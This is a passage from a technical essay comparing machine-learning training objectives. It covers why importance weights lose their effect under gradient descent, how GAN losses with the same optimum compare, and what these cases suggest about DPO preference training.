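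*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) gives a similar explanation in terms of representations. If one state always leads to a return of 5 and another leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability, both have a mean return of 5. A network can therefore predict the means without distinguishing the states, but it must distinguish them to predict the distributions, and the features it learns by doing so may help with other predictions. This can't be the only mechanism, because Imani and White, cited by Lyle and colleagues, found that a distributional loss improved regression accuracy even with fixed features. Lyle and colleagues also leave open whether predicting a distribution acts as a regulariser.

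### Weights that change the optimum but not the classifier

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by a chosen number. Developers use it when the proportions in the training data differ from those the model will face later. Suppose four examples have identical inputs, but three are labeled positive and one negative. With equal weights, the logistic loss is lowest when the classifier gives the positive class a probability of 75%. If the negative example has a weight of 3, the best probability is 50%. Because the classifier cannot fit all four labels, the weights determine which probability is best.

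A large network can often fit every label in its training set, so it does not have to get some examples wrong to get others right. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network on 10,000 small photographs of cats and dogs, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of dogs to 256 to 1 in favour of cats. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs no clear relationship remained.

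The differently weighted models also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random seed. The figures aren't directly comparable, because each weighted model's label was the majority vote of nine runs, which removes much of the variation between seeds.

One might expect this result for clear photographs, since a sufficiently flexible classifier can get every image right whatever the weights. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment after flipping 5% of the training labels in each class. With noisy labels, the weights change the population optimum even for an unrestricted model. If a dog label counts 256 times as much as a cat label, the best probability of "dog" for a photograph of a cat is

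(0.05 × 256) / (0.05 × 256 + 0.95) ≈ 0.93,

so the optimal classifier would call every photograph a dog. The trained network fitted the flipped labels too, and the weights still had little effect on its classifications.

### Why the weights fade

The implicit bias of gradient descent explains this. When a linear classifier can separate the two classes, the logistic loss has no finite minimum, just as the DPO loss has none for a pair with a single label. The predicted class depends only on the direction of the parameter vector. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, with small enough steps, this direction converges to the max-margin solution, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. The max-margin solution does not depend on where training starts, unlike the solution of the single underdetermined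 equation.

A problem with two examples shows what happens to the weights. The classifier computes the score w1·x1 + w2·x2 and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. The positive example is (1, 0), with a weight of 16, and the negative example is (0, −1), with a weight of 1. An exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, makes the total

16 exp(−w1) + exp(−w2).

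If both parameters start at zero and the steps are very small, then after training time t

w1 = log(1 + 16t) and w2 = log(1 + t).

The table follows the classifier's prediction for a new input, (1, −1.5).

| Training time t | w1 | w2 | w1/w2 | Prediction for (1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 0.69 | 4.09 | positive |
| 100 | 7.38 | 4.62 | 1.60 | positive |
| 1,000 | 9.68 | 6.91 | 1.40 | negative |
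| 1,000,000 | 16.59 | 13.82 | 1.20 | negative |

Without the weight of 16, the two parameters would always be equal and the prediction would be negative throughout. With it, the difference between the parameters approaches log 16, or about 2.77, because a margin larger by log 16 makes the exponential 16 times smaller and cancels the weight. Both parameters keep increasing, so this difference affects the classifier's direction less and less, and the direction approaches w1 = w2, the max-margin solution.

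This convergence is slow. The prediction changes at t ≈ 253 with a weight of 16, but only at about 65,500 with a weight of 256. For almost all datasets, the distance from the max-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the proportion of predicted paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Weights can therefore have a large effect in an ordinary training run, even though that effect would disappear with enough training.

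In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove that, for linear classifiers on separable data, the weights change the speed of convergence but not its limit. Giving larger weights to examples near the boundary can speed up convergence. They also prove that, for these classifiers, if some of the data are not separable, the weights determine a unique solution for that part, as in the example with four identical inputs.

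The theorem concerns linear models, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) points out that theorists can identify the limiting classifier only in a few settings. Even for two-layer linear networks, they have not proved that gradient descent reaches the best max-margin solution. The evidence for deep networks is mainly experimental. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) followed Byrd and Lipton's experiments with several architectures and also found that importance weighting had a strong effect early in training that later faded.

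### Ways to restore the effect

Stopping training early is the simplest way to keep the effect of the weights, but the strength of the effect then depends on how long training runs. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, also restored some of the effect, because it keeps the parameters from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the parameters this way and did not restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton object that developers would have to tune the penalty to get the intended weighting, although the penalty and the weighting have no obvious connection.

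Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, and upweighting the remaining examples to compensate did not undo it. This fits the theory, since the max-margin boundary depends on the positions of the training points and not on their weights.

With a different loss, importance weights can keep affecting the classifier however long training runs. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that fall as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. If the loss in the two-example problem were 1/margin at large margins, w1/w2 would approach the cube root of 16, or about 2.5, and the prediction for (1, −1.5) would stay positive. In the paper's tests on imbalanced image datasets, weighting with such a loss gave statistically significant gains over weighting with cross-entropy. Early stopping also improved accuracy with both losses.

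*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) keeps the exponential tail but multiplies the logits of each class by a different factor. In the two-example problem, halving the positive example's score would eventually make its margin twice the negative example's. Training then approaches a different separator, so the effect does not fade. Ordinary weights also keep their effect in models too small to fit all the data, the setting that *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies.

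In DPO, the effect of repeating some pairs more often could similarly fade as training continues, if each pair has one label and the policy can fit every label. In the restricted policy class that Gopalan and colleagues studied, by contrast, the mixture of pairs determined the optimum itself. The theorem doesn't cover language models, however, and DPO runs often last only a few epochs.

The theory gives another reason why held-out loss is a poor guide to quality. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier whose validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The loss rose because the growing parameters made the remaining mistakes more confident.

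### Adversarial losses with the same ideal solution

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The generator trains to make its images look real to the discriminator. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) restates a result that Goodfellow and colleagues proved in 2014. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

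D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x)).

Suppose the real data contain two images equally often, and the generator produces them 90% and 10% of the time. The best discriminator gives them probabilities of 0.36 and 0.83 of being real, so the generator can do better by producing the second image more often. At the equilibrium, the two distributions match and the discriminator gives both images a probability of one half.

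With this discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. The Wasserstein GAN instead minimises the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Both are zero only when the distributions match, but they differ elsewhere. If every real image is at 0 on a line and every generated image is at 0.1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. Moving the generated images to 10 leaves the divergence at log 2 but raises the distance to 10, so only the Wasserstein distance indicates which way the generated images should move.

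These results assume unlimited data and discriminators that can represent very large classes of functions. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for a high-dimensional normal distribution, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the true distribution and a finite sample from it is log 2, the largest possible value. A generator that reproduced only the training examples would therefore match the sample perfectly but have the largest possible divergence from the true distribution.

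A real discriminator has a limited number of parameters, p, and can detect only some differences between distributions. Arora and colleagues prove that, with roughly p/ε² training examples, the differences it can detect on the sample match those on the full distribution to within ε. The same bound implies that the discriminator can't distinguish the true distribution from one that contains only about p/ε² images, so the generator can fool it without learning the full distribution. More training examples don't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

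For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images, before constants and logarithmic factors. The CelebA dataset of faces has about 200,000. The theorem therefore shows that a generator can win without having learned the distribution, but not that ordinary discriminators would miss a severe lack of variety.

Arora and colleagues also prove that a large enough mixture of generators can reach an approximate equilibrium, though they note that gradient descent might not find it. Inspired by this result, they trained mixtures of five generators and five discriminators. A mixture reached an Inception Score (higher is better) of 7.72 on CIFAR-10 images, compared with 7.16 for a single pair and 7.34 for a single pair with five times as many parameters. Changing the model class improved the score without a new loss.

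### An equal budget for seven losses

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, tested seven GAN losses, trying 100 random combinations of settings for each loss on each dataset. All used the same architecture except BEGAN, which had a different kind of discriminator of similar size. For each loss, they chose the best settings and repeated the training with 50 random seeds. The table gives the average Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that an image classifier extracts from real and generated images, with lower values being better.

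| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax GAN (original loss) | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least-squares GAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

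Lucic and colleagues conclude that most of these models can reach similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts, and that none consistently beats the non-saturating GAN. The table only partly supports this. The CelebA scores range from 30.0 to 65.6, but the standard deviation between seeds is at most 4.2. The Wasserstein GAN also has a lower average score than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, though the difference on MNIST is negligible.

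Their case is stronger for developers with a limited budget. A worse loss often beat a better one when it was given many more attempts, and with a small budget they could find no statistically significant differences between losses. The Wasserstein GAN was also more sensitive than the non-saturating GAN when they narrowed the search to settings that had worked on another dataset. The ranking by best score therefore leaves out differences in how much work it takes to reach that score. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) likewise describes GAN training as dependent on extensive tuning and many "tricks".

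The first two rows of the table are the closest parallel to DPO. Both GANs use the same discriminator loss and have the same ideal solution. The minimax generator minimises log(1 − D), while the non-saturating generator minimises −log D, where D is the probability the discriminator assigns to a generated image being real. When D is 1%, the gradient with respect to the discriminator's logit has size 0.01 for the first loss and 0.99 for the second. The non-saturating generator therefore gets a much stronger signal when its images are poor, and it scored better on every dataset.

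Similar FIDs would not show that two generators had learned the same distribution. A generator that only stored the training images would have an excellent FID, so the measure can't detect the failure that Arora and colleagues describe. Lucic and colleagues also used simple images of triangles, for which they could estimate both sample quality and how many kinds of triangle the generator could produce. Many models did poorly when judged on both, even with extensive tuning.

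They warn that larger networks and harder datasets could reveal bigger differences. *StudioGAN* (2022), a later benchmark with seven architectures and four adversarial losses, found clear differences between architectures. StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN, and it was harder to train on data with large differences between classes.

### Features that recur

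The theorems for distributional reinforcement learning, GANs and preference training assume that the model can treat every case separately or represent almost any function. When a network shares parameters across cases, the methods can give different results. Losses with the same optimum can also correct the same error by different amounts. This is true of the two GAN generator losses, and of online DPO and the squared loss that Shi and colleagues used for RLHF.

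The length of training affects the comparison in all these areas. C51's lead over DQN on the control tasks was temporary, importance weights gradually lose their effect, and Lucic and colleagues scored each GAN run at its best point during training. Unequal tuning can distort comparisons of GAN losses, as it can comparisons of DPO variants. It matters less for importance weights, because theory predicts that their effect fades, and the fading appeared across weight ratios, architectures and datasets.

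Of these areas, only distributional reinforcement learning has a proof that two methods agree after every update. In importance weighting, the optima differ but gradient descent leads to nearly the same classifier, whereas in preference training, methods with the same optimum can produce different models. The starting point also eventually stops mattering in importance weighting, but the optimum in preference training explicitly depends on the reference policy.

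None of the three cases reproduces the gap between offline and online training. Lyle and colleagues gave both learners the same experience in their proofs, importance weighting uses a fixed dataset, and a GAN's generator always trains on its own current samples. These cases therefore provide no independent evidence about why DPO often does better with fresh responses from the policy.
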